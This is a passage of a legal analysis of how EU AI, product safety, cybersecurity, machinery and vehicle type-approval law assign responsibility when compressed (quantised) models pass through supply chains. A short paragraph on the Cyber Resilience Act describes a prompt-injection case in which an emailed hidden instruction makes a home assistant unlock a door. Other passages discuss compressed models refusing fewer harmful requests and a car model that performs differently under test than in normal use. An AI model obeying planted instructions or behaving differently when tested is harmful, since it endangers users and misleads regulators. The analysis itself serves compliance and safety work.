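Read literally, these rules treat volunteers strangely. Someone who runs an open-source conversion program on A's model and posts the result must reach a written agreement with C, but the program's author owes C nothing. Volunteers and small software firms publish a large share of the compressed models that people download, and they will not negotiate with medical device makers they don't know. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes the platforms that host these models as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

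Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider for that system. The duty would apply to B if it sells C chips for the monitor and helps fit the model to them, but not if C only downloads B's file from a public catalogue. This would spare suppliers who don't know where their work ends up, but Article 25(4) contains no such limit, and a court might not accept it. The limit would also leave C with the least information about the files that are easiest to obtain.

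If the chip allows it, C could avoid this problem by converting A's weights itself, so that it knows exactly how the conversion was done. Kurt quantised an 8-billion-weight model on a server in less than half a minute. C would then need information from A about the training, but none from B about the rounding.

### How information gets from A to C

Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, so on a strict reading C needs one with B and another with A. Schnurr considers this unworkable in long chains, where the provider may not know who all the suppliers are. He recommends that information follow existing contracts, so that C would deal only with B, and B would obtain whatever it needed from A. Recital 88 offers some support for this approach, since it refers to parts that the provider itself incorporates into the system.

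This works well when each company buys from the one before it. In an open-weight chain, B usually has no contract with A beyond a public licence, which gives B no right to ask questions. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not cover exchanges further up the chain and calls for official guidance on them.

The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) allows national authorities to request items from a model's documentation through the AI Office, for example to check a high-risk system whose provider did not make the underlying model. An authority investigating C's monitor might therefore see details of A's training that C never saw. But if A's open licence exempts it from keeping this documentation, there may be nothing to request. B isn't the model's provider, so it has no such documentation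 to keep.

### What C needs from B

Schnurr proposes that, at a minimum, suppliers should provide all the information relevant to compliance that the high-risk provider cannot reasonably obtain itself. Schnurr does not discuss quantisation, but the table applies this proposal to B's conversion.

| What C would ask for | Why C needs it | Whether C could find out alone |
|---|---|---|
| The exact release of A's model that B converted | To run the original and the 4-bit version on the same nights | Only if B's file or web page records it |
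| The method and the number of bits in each layer | To see which parts of the model lost most precision | Usually from an open file format, but often not from a file compiled for one chip |
| The calibration text and any data B used for retraining | To judge whether B's sample resembled medical readings, and whether retraining could have weakened safety | No |
| Safety results before and after conversion | To learn whether a fault came from B or was there already | Yes, if C has both versions and can run them |
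| Known faults and later corrections | To plan trials and updates | Not reliably |

B's clearest obligation should be to hand over the data in the third row, because nobody can reconstruct a calibration text from the rounded weights. The legal basis depends on what B did with the data. If B retrained the model, Article 10 requires C to account for the quality of the training data, and Schnurr's list for that article includes the type and content of the data, known gaps and the results of any bias checks. If B only used the text to choose how to round the weights, it may not count as training data. C would then do better to rely on Article 15, which requires accuracy and robustness. Schnurr's list for that article includes anything that might cause performance to deteriorate, which could include an unsuitable calibration text.

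B has better grounds to resist the request for safety results. Schnurr proposes that suppliers report the scope of any testing they have done, so a supplier that has done none could truthfully say so. Article 25(4) requires B to provide help, but it is unclear whether this includes running new tests for C. C could argue that the generally acknowledged state of the art now includes comparing safety before and after compression, since experiments such as Kadadekar's have shown how much an ordinary quality check can miss. B could reply that C can run the comparison itself.

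B's reply is partly convincing for the monitor. B can measure how often its 4-bit model refuses harmful requests, but it has no patient recordings, so it can't measure how often a summary omits a fall in oxygen. C would gain more from technical access, such as a 16-bit build that runs on the same software as the 4-bit one. C could then run both on the same recorded nights and count the omissions. If the 16-bit version omitted one fall in 2,000 and the 4-bit version one in 500, C would have good reason to suspect the conversion and ask B for a different one.

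According to Schnurr, C's requests for information must concern a specific obligation that C has to fulfil, and suppliers may decline broad or speculative questions. He suggests that C should be able to ask for more information about parts that have a greater effect on the system's risks. By that standard, C could ask B detailed questions about the model that writes the summaries, but not about one that only dims the screen at night.

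The agreement should oblige B to report new faults and changes to its conversion software without being asked, because C cannot ask about a fault it has never heard of. C should also tell B about faults it discovers, such as a conversion that drops readings, so that B can warn its other customers.

### Trade secrets

B may regard its calibration text and rounding method as trade secrets, particularly if they make its chips faster than a competitor's. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets only in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3, so it covers what C must give the maintenance firm but not what B must give C. This could be a drafting error, because paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and does not require anyone to share information. Under Recital 88, suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets, which partly fills the gap, but a recital only helps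 to interpret the law.

Schnurr proposes that the way information is shared should depend on how sensitive it is. B could publish the number of bits and the intended uses of its model, and give C its test results under a confidentiality agreement. It could show its calibration text to an independent laboratory, which would confirm to C, without sharing the text, that it included tables of medical readings.

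B might prefer to give its most sensitive information to a public authority. Schnurr points out that the Act currently provides no separate legal basis for this, because Article 25(4) requires B to help C, and telling an authority does not by itself enable C to do anything. A laboratory's report fits the wording better because C receives the result.

### Licences, disclaimers and bans on high-risk use

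Most companies that use an open-weight model never negotiate with its developer. Their only agreement is the licence, which usually leaves testing to the user. Alibaba releases Qwen3-8B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides the work "as is", without warranties, and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence contains a similar disclaimer.

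Both licences cover derivatives, including quantised versions, but require little disclosure of how they were made. Under Apache 2.0, B must mark the files it has changed, but does not have to describe the changes or report their effect on safety. Meta requires anyone who redistributes Llama 3.1 or a derivative to include the licence and its acceptable use rules, so C receives Meta's restrictions but not B's calibration text.

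Such a disclaimer affects what C can claim from A or B under their contract, but it does not cancel a duty that the Act imposes on A or B. A standard licence is also unlikely to count as the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, because it does not specify any information or assistance. It might come closer if it referred to thorough public documentation that answered C's questions.

Some suppliers go further and forbid certain uses. Meta's rules for Llama 3.1 prohibit its use in operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. Qualcomm's catalogue entry for Qwen3-8B excludes use in law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure. Both lists overlap with the AI Act's high-risk uses, but neither bans all high-risk systems.

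Under Article 25(2), a clear ban on high-risk use ends the duty to cooperate. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use must still help when its product ends up in a high-risk system. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires it to help. But it would be strange to require B to support a use it had expressly forbidden, and C would be breaking B's terms by using the model in such a system.

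Schnurr's companion paper proposes a compromise in which a supplier could exclude high-risk uses in its terms, but the exclusion would not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning a high-risk system and knew of and accepted that use. If B's engineers spent three months fitting the model to C's monitor, a sentence in B's online terms forbidding medical use should not release B from its duty to explain the conversion. This seems fair, but if every chip vendor banned high-risk use and stayed away from medical customers, C might find no supplier willing to explain its model. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk providers if the duty to share information seems excessive or uncertain.

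### What a contract can and cannot move

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendment, advises companies to settle in their contracts who handles documentation, testing, logging, model updates, failure modes and audits. C can pay D to run the 10,000 recorded nights, or require B to give three months' notice before changing its conversion software. C can also require B or D to reimburse the cost of any recall their mistakes cause.

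Schnurr concludes from the mandatory wording of Article 25(4) that a supplier within its scope cannot waive the duty, although the parties can decide how to fulfil it. An agreement in which B promised C no help would not satisfy the Act, even if C had signed it in return for a lower price.

Only one of the rules on who becomes a provider expressly allows companies to agree otherwise by contract. If a hospital supplier sells C's monitor under its own brand, the two companies can agree that C keeps the provider's obligations. The Act has no equivalent wording for a company that substantially modifies a system, gives it a high-risk purpose or sells another company's safety component with its own product. If C sells D's summary software as part of the monitor under C's name, C is the provider even if the contract makes D "responsible for AI Act compliance".

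Suppose an authority finds that the monitor misses too many falls in oxygen and orders C to withdraw it. C cannot refuse because D had promised to do the testing. C can claim its losses from D, but may recover little if D is a start-up with ten employees. The German AI association KIBV (2026) is concerned about firms in D's position, and called on lawmakers to prevent companies from using contracts to shift compliance obligations onto smaller providers. The amended Article 25 contains no such ban, so a small integrator still depends on its bargaining power.

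Contracts are particularly important after an accident. If a patient is harmed, C has to report and investigate the incident under medical device law, because Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports about medical devices to breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. According to Schnurr, suppliers have to help with serious incidents only as far as Article 25(4) requires. That article covers help that C needs to comply with the AI Act, so B could object that it doesn't cover an investigation under another law. C should therefore have B and D agree in advance to help, and to keep the weights, settings and data behind every version they deliver for as long as hospitals use the monitor. Because the model runs on the device, C can design the monitor to keep its own logs, which a company that rents a model over the internet often cannot do.

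C can start from a template. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) includes a clause on third-party suppliers to providers. Article 25(4) also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, free of charge. The amendment added AI models to the duty but not to the sentence about model contract terms, which still lists only tools, services, components and processes. The office could presumably treat an AI model as a component.

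Public hospitals buying the finished monitor have a separate template, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which is a working document and not an official position. Its terms bind only the hospital and C, though they could give C a reason to ask more of B. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 revision for leaving the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity unchanged except for a new cross-reference to the AI Act. A hospital that wants a limit on omitted falls in oxygen, or a new test after every compression, would be wise to write those terms itself.

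## Safety law for phones, home devices and machinery

C's medical monitor is a high-risk AI system, but C's home assistant probably isn't, and neither is an ordinary chat app on a phone. Under Recital 166 of the AI Act, the General Product Safety Regulation is the "safety net" for products that aren't high-risk. Two other laws apply to devices that run AI. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products, and the Machinery Regulation covers factory robots and other machines. Each of these three laws has its own test for when a company that changes a product takes on the manufacturer's duties.

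### The Blue Guide's test

All three tests resemble the one in the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules. Under that test, a changed product counts as new, and whoever changed it becomes its manufacturer, if (1) its performance, purpose or type has been altered in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, (2) the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen, and (3) someone then supplies the changed product or, under some laws, puts it into use.

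The guide treats software updates that don't affect compliance as maintenance, so an update can make a product more dangerous without making it a new product if no rule covers the danger. The General Product Safety Regulation and the Machinery Regulation base their tests on risk, while the Cyber Resilience Act's test is mainly about compliance.

### Consumer products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024. It requires companies to supply consumers only with products that pose no risk, or only the minimum risk compatible with their use. Under Article 13, a company other than the manufacturer takes on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a product, physically or digitally. A modification is substantial if it affects safety and meets three conditions:

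- The original risk assessment did not foresee the change.
- The change created a new hazard, altered the nature of an existing one or increased the level of risk.
- Consumers did not make the change themselves, or have it made for them, for their own use.

The modifier must then analyse the product's risks before selling it and keep technical documentation for ten years. If the product is dangerous, the modifier must correct or recall it and warn consumers and the authorities. These duties cover only the modified part, unless the modification affects the safety of the product. A modification must affect safety to count as substantial, so the duties will probably cover the whole product in most cases.

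As written, this test suits a compressed model well. Article 6 lists what to consider when judging a product's safety, including the risk to children, any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", and the effect of separate items that change how the product works, which could include a downloaded model file.

However, Article 13 rarely applies to the devices that run AI, because Article 2 excludes products covered by harmonisation legislation, the EU laws that set common requirements for particular kinds of product. Phones and Wi-Fi speakers fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, so a company that modifies one does not become its manufacturer under Article 13. The manufacturer's detailed duties in Article 9 do not apply to these products either. The general duty to supply only safe products still applies to risks that no other EU law covers, and a duty to report accidents also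 remains.

The law may treat apps differently. From December 2027, Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act will restore Articles 9 and 13 for connected products that have no specific safety requirements under other harmonisation laws. D's chat app for phones could qualify, if an app counts as an "item" in the regulation's definition of a product. C's speaker would not, because radio equipment law already sets safety requirements for it. A company that repackaged D's app with a 4-bit model could therefore become its manufacturer, while a company that made the same change to C's speaker would not. There is no obvious safety reason for this difference.

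### Connected products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Article 2 excludes medical devices and vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety rules, so the Act applies to C's home assistant but not to C's monitor or a car.

Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a product reaches the market, that either alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product or affects its compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. These requirements include protecting data from unauthorised access and limiting the ways an attacker could get in. A company that makes a substantial modification and supplies the product becomes the manufacturer of the changed part, or of the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security.

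In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent summary by cyberresilienceact.eu, whether a change counts as substantial depends on how it affects cybersecurity risk, not on its size. The manufacturer should consider whether an update creates new routes or scenarios for attack, or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. A security fix that adds no new risk and doesn't change the product's purpose is generally not substantial.

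The law firm Addleshaw Goddard listed the earlier draft's examples of updates that may be substantial: adding remote connectivity, making a monitoring app collect personal data, and changing encryption in a way that affects compliance. Under recital 39, the same test applies to a new feature whether or not it is bundled with a security fix.

Quantisation changes nearly every weight in a model but adds no connection and no new kind of input, so it will often fall outside this test. Quantisation could matter if the assistant acts on text from strangers. Suppose C's assistant reads out emails and can unlock the front door, and a burglar sends an email with a hidden instruction to unlock it. If the 4-bit model obeys such instructions more often than the 16-bit one did, a known attack has become more likely to succeed. The experiments on refusals did not measure this, so C would have to test it.

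The Act's main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Products sold before 11 December 2027 come under the main rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Even then, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer does not have to make the entire product comply with the Act.

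According to Orrick, manufacturers must keep their risk assessments up to date whether or not an update is substantial. They must test their products regularly throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years, and look for new threats instead of repeating the same tests.

B has duties only if it places software on the market. Free open-source software usually doesn't count as placed on the market, but it can if a company uses it to make money from other products. B gives away its conversion software to sell chips, so B could be the manufacturer of that software even if it is open source. The 4-bit model is a harder case, because the Act defines software as computer code and a model file consists mostly of numbers. Whether or not B has duties, C must exercise due diligence when it builds other companies' components into its product.

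### Machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes cars. It also excludes household appliances, audio and video equipment, and information technology equipment that fall under EU electrical or radio rules. It therefore covers a factory robot but not phones or C's home assistant.

Suppose a robot arm has a camera and a model that stops the arm when a worker comes close. A maintenance firm replaces the model with a 4-bit version that detects people 0.2 seconds later. If the arm moves at 2 metres per second, it travels another 40 centimetres before it begins to stop. The risk of injury has plainly risen, but that alone does not make the change substantial. Under Article 3(16), a substantial modification must meet all of these conditions:

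- It happens after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

If the arm now needs a light barrier wired into its safety controls, the change is substantial, so the maintenance firm becomes the manufacturer under Article 18 and must put the arm through a new conformity assessment. If an ordinary fence would be enough, the last condition probably isn't met. It may also not be met if the obvious remedy is to reinstall the old model, although the arm is more dangerous until someone does so. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, summarises the test as covering unforeseen changes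 that affect compliance, for example by creating a hazard. That summary omits the last condition, which matters a lot for AI because the natural way to correct a faulty model is to change it rather than add a guard.

The regulation has stricter rules for machines that learn. A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that an outside body must always assess. One includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and another covers machines with such systems built in. A safety model that keeps adjusting its weights on the factory floor clearly falls under these rules. A 4-bit model whose weights stay fixed after installation does not evolve in the ordinary sense, even though its developer used machine learning to create it. Its maker could therefore argue that outside assessment is not compulsory, and the same argument would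 cover most compressed models.

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which removed most of the Act's direct effect on machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, accuracy, human oversight, quality management, logs and incident reports. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, says a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

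Article 25 of the AI Act, on modifiers and suppliers, is not on the list of rules that the Commission must carry over. Unless the Commission carries it over anyway, the maintenance firm's position will depend on the Machinery Regulation's narrower test, and the robot's manufacturer will have no right under Article 25 to ask B how it compressed the model.

### How the tests differ

| Source | Harm covered | Trigger | Who becomes manufacturer |
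|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Whatever the relevant product law covers | Unforeseen change to performance, purpose or type that alters the hazard or raises the risk | Whoever makes the change, once the product is supplied or put into use |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Harm to consumers' health and safety | Unforeseen change that alters or adds a hazard or raises the risk | Whoever makes the change, except consumers acting for their own use |
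| Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity risks | Change that affects compliance with cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose | Whoever makes the change and supplies the product |
| Machinery Regulation | Harm to people and, where relevant, animals, property and the environment | Unplanned change that adds a hazard or raises a risk and makes certain new protection necessary | Whoever makes the change, except non-professional users acting for their own use |

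A company that uses the same compressed model to modify several kinds of product may therefore need a separate legal analysis for each. The European Parliament has called for a clear, harmonised definition of substantial modification that laws for particular products could build on. The planned "European product act" may be an opportunity to write one. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in June that the act would group together reviews of the general framework for product rules, standardisation and market surveillance.

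### A 4-bit update for the home assistant

Suppose C starts selling its home assistant in January 2028 with A's 16-bit model. That autumn, C updates every speaker to B's 4-bit version of the model to free memory for a new feature. The old model refuses 97 of 100 test requests for dangerous advice, while the new one refuses 60. One of the requests is for a stronger drain cleaner made from household products. The old model declines, but the new one gives a recipe that releases chlorine gas.

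Under the General Product Safety Regulation, this is better described as a higher risk than as a new hazard, since the old model also answered three of the 100 requests. The regulation defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, so C could estimate the change. If the speaker is in a million homes and one home in 10,000 makes such a request each year, the speakers would receive 100 of these requests a year. The old model would answer three and the new one 40. If one answer in ten leads to a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries rises from 0.3 to 4 a year.

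C must act on this because the general safety duty applies to every speaker it sells with the new model. Article 13 is not the source of that duty, since C was already the manufacturer and the speaker's Wi-Fi connection takes the product outside that article. It is less clear how the duty applies to speakers already in people's homes, because the duty governs the supply of products and C supplied those speakers before the update. An authority could argue that the update made them new products under the Blue Guide's test. It could also rely on EU market surveillance law, which allows authorities to act against a product that endangers its users even if the product meets every technical requirement.

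If someone is seriously hurt, Article 20 requires C to notify the authorities without undue delay once it knows that the product caused the accident. This duty still applies to Wi-Fi products. But a speaker that runs its model locally may not send C a record of the conversation, so C might hear of the accident only if the family complains.

The update is probably not a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody attacked the speaker; its owner asked a question and got a bad answer. C still has to review its cybersecurity risk assessment, and the update could count as a substantial modification if the new model is also easier for outsiders to manipulate. The Machinery Regulation does not apply.

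None of the three laws requires B to do anything about the lost refusals. Schnurr discusses a similar case under the AI Act, in which a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment system and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The replacement could be a substantial modification, but only because the system is high-risk.

### Where harmful text fits badly

Product safety law fits the drain cleaner case well because the user is physically injured. C could still object that the speaker itself did not injure anyone and that the user chose to mix the chemicals. This objection is not very strong if C sells the speaker as a source of household advice, because following that advice is then a foreseeable use.

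Other harmful answers are harder to bring under these laws. A phishing email costs its victim money, which is not harm to health or safety. The Cyber Resilience Act is also of little help, because the user who requests the email intends the harm and no attacker has broken into the speaker. A stereotyped answer may be unfair without harming anyone's health. Instructions for a weapon could lead to severe injuries, but the victim would probably not be the consumer who owns the speaker, and C would argue that a deliberate crime is not a normal or foreseeable use of its product.

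Product safety law may cover psychological harm. The recitals of the General Product Safety Regulation mention the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. An assistant that encourages a depressed teenager to self-harm could therefore be a dangerous product. That reading is easier to defend for a speaker sold to families than for a specialist tool that a child is unlikely to use.

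An authority would also have to decide how many dangerous answers are too many. The regulation sets no acceptable refusal rate, and under Article 6(2) a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists or greater safety is feasible. C could therefore argue that the 16-bit model's better record does not show that the 4-bit model is dangerous. Where no recognised standard settles the matter, Article 8 directs authorities to consider the state of the art and the safety consumers can reasonably expect. The published experiments on compression would be useful evidence of the state of the art. A parent who has used the speaker safely for months might reasonably expect that an update will not make it explain how to produce poisonous gas.

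## Who answers for a vehicle under type approval

Unlike a home assistant, a car can't go on sale until an approval authority has certified that its type meets the rules, a procedure called type approval. Suppose A trains a driving model, B quantises it for its own chip, and C, a carmaker, builds the result into its cars. Vehicle law makes C answer to the authority for the whole car, including the weights that A trained and B quantised.

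### What the AI Act leaves to vehicle law

C's driving model is almost certainly high-risk, because its failure would endanger people. Even so, few of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 2(2), which now limits the rules for high-risk AI in vehicles and other Section B products to these:

- Article 6(1), which classifies such systems as high-risk
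- Article 60a, which allows tests in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws

The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) will also apply, but only to the extent that vehicle law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

The list omits the duties to test a system before sale and to keep it accurate, both of which C has for its medical monitor. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 of the Act amend two vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. These articles have applied since the July amendment entered into force. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives that date as 27 July in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026).

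Equivalent requirements must apply to machinery by August 2028, but there is no such deadline for vehicles, and the wording "taking into account" leaves the Commission more freedom. A recital says only that laws such as those for vehicles will incorporate the requirements "in due course". Until then, C's duties come almost entirely from existing vehicle law.

Under Article 60a, a country may let C test its driving system in real-world conditions, to check it against the AI Act's requirements before vehicle law contains them. The country must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission, and C must agree a test plan with the authority. Each country decides whether to allow these tests, so C might be able to test in one country but not in its neighbour.

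### One manufacturer for the whole car

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) makes the manufacturer responsible for all aspects of type approval, "irrespective of whether or not that person is directly involved in all stages" of design and construction. C is therefore responsible to the authority even if B chose the rounding. C must also ensure conformity of production, which means that every car it produces matches the approved type. If C installs a new build of the model from B halfway through a production run, the later cars may not match.

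A and B normally have no duties to the authority. Suppliers can obtain separate approval for some components, but the regulation counts only devices as components, and only where a specific vehicle rule provides for their approval. A file of weights hardly fits that definition. An authority can still trace the supply chain, because C must disclose who supplied its systems and parts. Authorities can also demand access to software and algorithms when they check vehicles on the market.

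Article 13(5), which reads like a response to the diesel emissions scandal, could matter for early exit. It prohibits a manufacturer from designing a vehicle to perform differently in tests if the vehicle then breaks the rules in normal use. Suppose C's driving model uses all 32 layers during a short test but stops at layer 20 when the chip gets hot on a long summer drive. If the shallower model no longer meets the requirements, C has breached this rule, even if C only wanted to protect the chip.

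When a car does not conform to the rules, Article 14 requires C to correct, withdraw or recall it and to inform the approval authority immediately. If the car presents a serious risk, C must also give details to the authorities that monitor the market.

Those authorities test relatively few cars themselves. Each year, a country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with 2 million registrations would have to run 50 tests, at least ten of them on emissions. These tests may well miss a weakness in C's driving model, so the authorities depend heavily on what C tests and reports.

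### When a second company changes the vehicle

Vehicle law has long dealt with products that several companies build in turn. For example, C may build a van's bare chassis and cab, and another company, E, may turn it into an ambulance. In multi-stage type approval, each manufacturer is responsible for what it adds. A manufacturer that modifies something approved at an earlier stage is responsible for the approval and production of "the modified components, systems or separate technical units". Under the detailed rules, E takes over responsibility for an earlier part only if it changes the part so much that the earlier approval becomes invalid.

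The table applies these rules to C's driving model.

| Change | Who answers to the authority |
|---|---|
| C fits B's 4-bit model before the van's first approval | C |
| E adds an ambulance body and leaves the driving system alone | E for the body, C for the driving system |
| E moves the front camera and retrains the model for the new position, which invalidates the earlier approval | E for the altered driving system |
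| A dealer installs a different model before selling the van, which may then no longer comply | The dealer, whom the law treats as the manufacturer |
| A garage alters the model in a van that a customer already owns | Mostly a matter for national law |

Unlike the AI Act's one-third test, these rules don't depend on how much computing a company used. E could become responsible for the driving system by retraining the model for an afternoon. The threshold for the dealer is even lower, because a change counts if it means the vehicle "may no longer comply".

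E could also make the driving system less safe without changing it. An ambulance body might add a tonne of weight, so the van would need more room to stop than the model allows for. The authority should catch this, since it must verify that the completed vehicle meets all the requirements before granting final approval. This check on the finished product is one reason multi-stage approval might also suit AI outside vehicles.

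The earlier manufacturer must tell the next one about any change that may affect an approval, no later than the day it starts building the incomplete vehicle. If C switches to a 4-bit model and the change could affect the approval, C must tell E. Article 13(2) does not require E to tell C what E later did to the model. It also does not require B to tell C about B's rounding, because B is a supplier and not an earlier-stage manufacturer.

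### How a carmaker judges a software update

Carmakers now update software in cars that people already own, often by wireless ("over-the-air") download. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) sets the rules for these updates. Countries write such regulations together at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), and the EU has applied this one to new types of car since July 2022.

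Before C can obtain approval, it needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The British approval authority explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this differs from conventional vehicle rules because the authority audits the manufacturer's procedures and interviews the people involved. RDW, the Dutch authority, describes the same division of work in *Software updates*. The manufacturer is responsible for cybersecurity and related systems, and RDW checks whether it takes up that responsibility.

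For each update, C has to work through a series of checks and record the results:

1. It identifies the cars that will receive the update and confirms that the update suits their last known hardware and software.
2. It identifies other systems in the car that depend on the one it is changing.
3. It assesses whether the update affects any approved system or any value on which an approval rests.
4. It assesses whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval, and whether the old test results still cover the car.
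5. It assesses whether the update affects anything else that the car needs to run safely.

C must also confirm that the update has passed its own verification and validation. If the update affects an approval, C must contact the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for a new test report. A larger change needs an extension of the existing approval or a new approval.

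The RX software identification number (RXSWIN) is a code that identifies the software that matters for approval under a particular UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so R157SWIN is the code for Regulation 157. C must change the code whenever a software change leads to an extension or a new approval. An inspector can plug a reader into the car, see the code and look up which software versions belong to it. C also keeps a checksum for each version, a short value calculated from the file, which would reveal a change to even one weight but not whether the change made the model less safe.

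Approval of the update may not be enough for cars already on the road. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) noted that registered cars also come under national registration law, and called for countries to harmonise those laws. UN experts are still working on the details. A working document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets an amended version of the regulation as requiring an identification number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when updating registered cars, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for the system it covers.

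### A driving model quantised again for a new chip

Suppose C obtained approval for its car with an 8-bit driving model. Two years later, B releases a cheaper chip that runs 4-bit weights, and B quantises A's model again for that chip. C wants to put the new chip in new cars and send a 4-bit version of the model to older cars to free memory.

Regulation 156 clearly covers the weights because it defines software as digital data and instructions. C therefore can't argue that a file of numbers is not software, as a company might under the Cyber Resilience Act. The regulation's definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a new confidence threshold for early exit would probably count as an update.

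It is harder to decide whether the old test results still cover the car. C could argue that the function hasn't changed, since the car still steers, brakes and keeps its distance. The authority could reply that the results came from a different set of weights. A numerical example shows why C should not settle this by argument.

At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres per second. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to react, the car covers 9 metres before it starts to brake. On a dry road, where braking slows it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 75 metres to stop, or 84 in total. Suppose the 8-bit model detects a stationary car at 110 metres and the 4-bit model detects it at 95. Both versions stop in time, so both pass a test on a dry road. On a wet road, where braking slows the car by only 5 metres per second every second, the total stopping distance rises to 99 metres. The 8-bit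 version still stops in time, but the 4-bit version hits the stationary car at about 23 km/h.

A pass on the original test would therefore be weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one. C needs to compare the two versions on the actual chip and at the limits of what the car can do. Published research on compression won't help C much, because the experiments mostly tested chat models.

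For new cars, the change of chip alone gives C a reason to consult the authority, since approval documents describe hardware as well as software. For older cars, C has to confirm that the 4-bit build runs properly on the old chip. The version B made for the new chip may not run properly on the old one, so C could end up with two 4-bit models that behave differently and need separate tests.

If information needed for the approval checks is confidential, the manufacturer or its suppliers, such as B, must still give the authority enough of it to carry out the checks, and the authority must keep it confidential. This could cover B's calibration images, but they would go to the authority, and C would still depend on its contract with B for access to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group is discussing whether components and separate technical units could have their own approvals under the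 rules on cybersecurity and software updates. That might eventually let B seek approval for a complete driving computer and answer for it directly.

Cars are better protected than C's medical monitor against changes by outsiders. C must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and guard the identification numbers or software versions against unauthorised changes. A garage that wanted to install its own 4-bit model would probably have to break through these protections.

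In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in the United States after a new version of its driver-assistance software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking in some of them. Tesla told the American road safety regulator that the fault came from a breakdown in communication between two chips in the car. It withdrew the update and sent out a corrected version within days. The fault arose from the way the software ran on particular hardware, not from compression, and a test of the model alone in a data centre could easily have missed it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so no authority had approved the software beforehand. Under Regulation 156, Tesla would have had to assess and record the update's effects before releasing it, but whether it found the fault would still have depended on how well it tested.

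### What the rules for automated driving demand

Besides the general rules on updates, C has to meet the rules for the kind of driving its system does. In assisted driving, the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving, while in automated driving the system takes over, at least for a time.

| Rule | What it covers | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises | Proof that the car keeps the driver attentive, tests on a track and on public roads, and reports of safety problems in use |
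| UN Regulation 157 | Systems that drive in a lane on motorway-type roads and ask the driver to take over when necessary | A safety concept for the authority to audit, tests such as another car cutting in, and a device that records when the system was driving |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles | A safety management system, an assessment of the design, tests on a track and on roads, and reports from use |
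| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones | A safety case, a safety management system, tests and monitoring after sale |

The European Commission's *Regulatory acts containing the technical specifications* (2022) lists the third of these rules as the EU's act for approving fully automated vehicles. All four put the duties on the manufacturer seeking approval, so if C uses A's model, C must explain to the authority how the system works and why it is safe.

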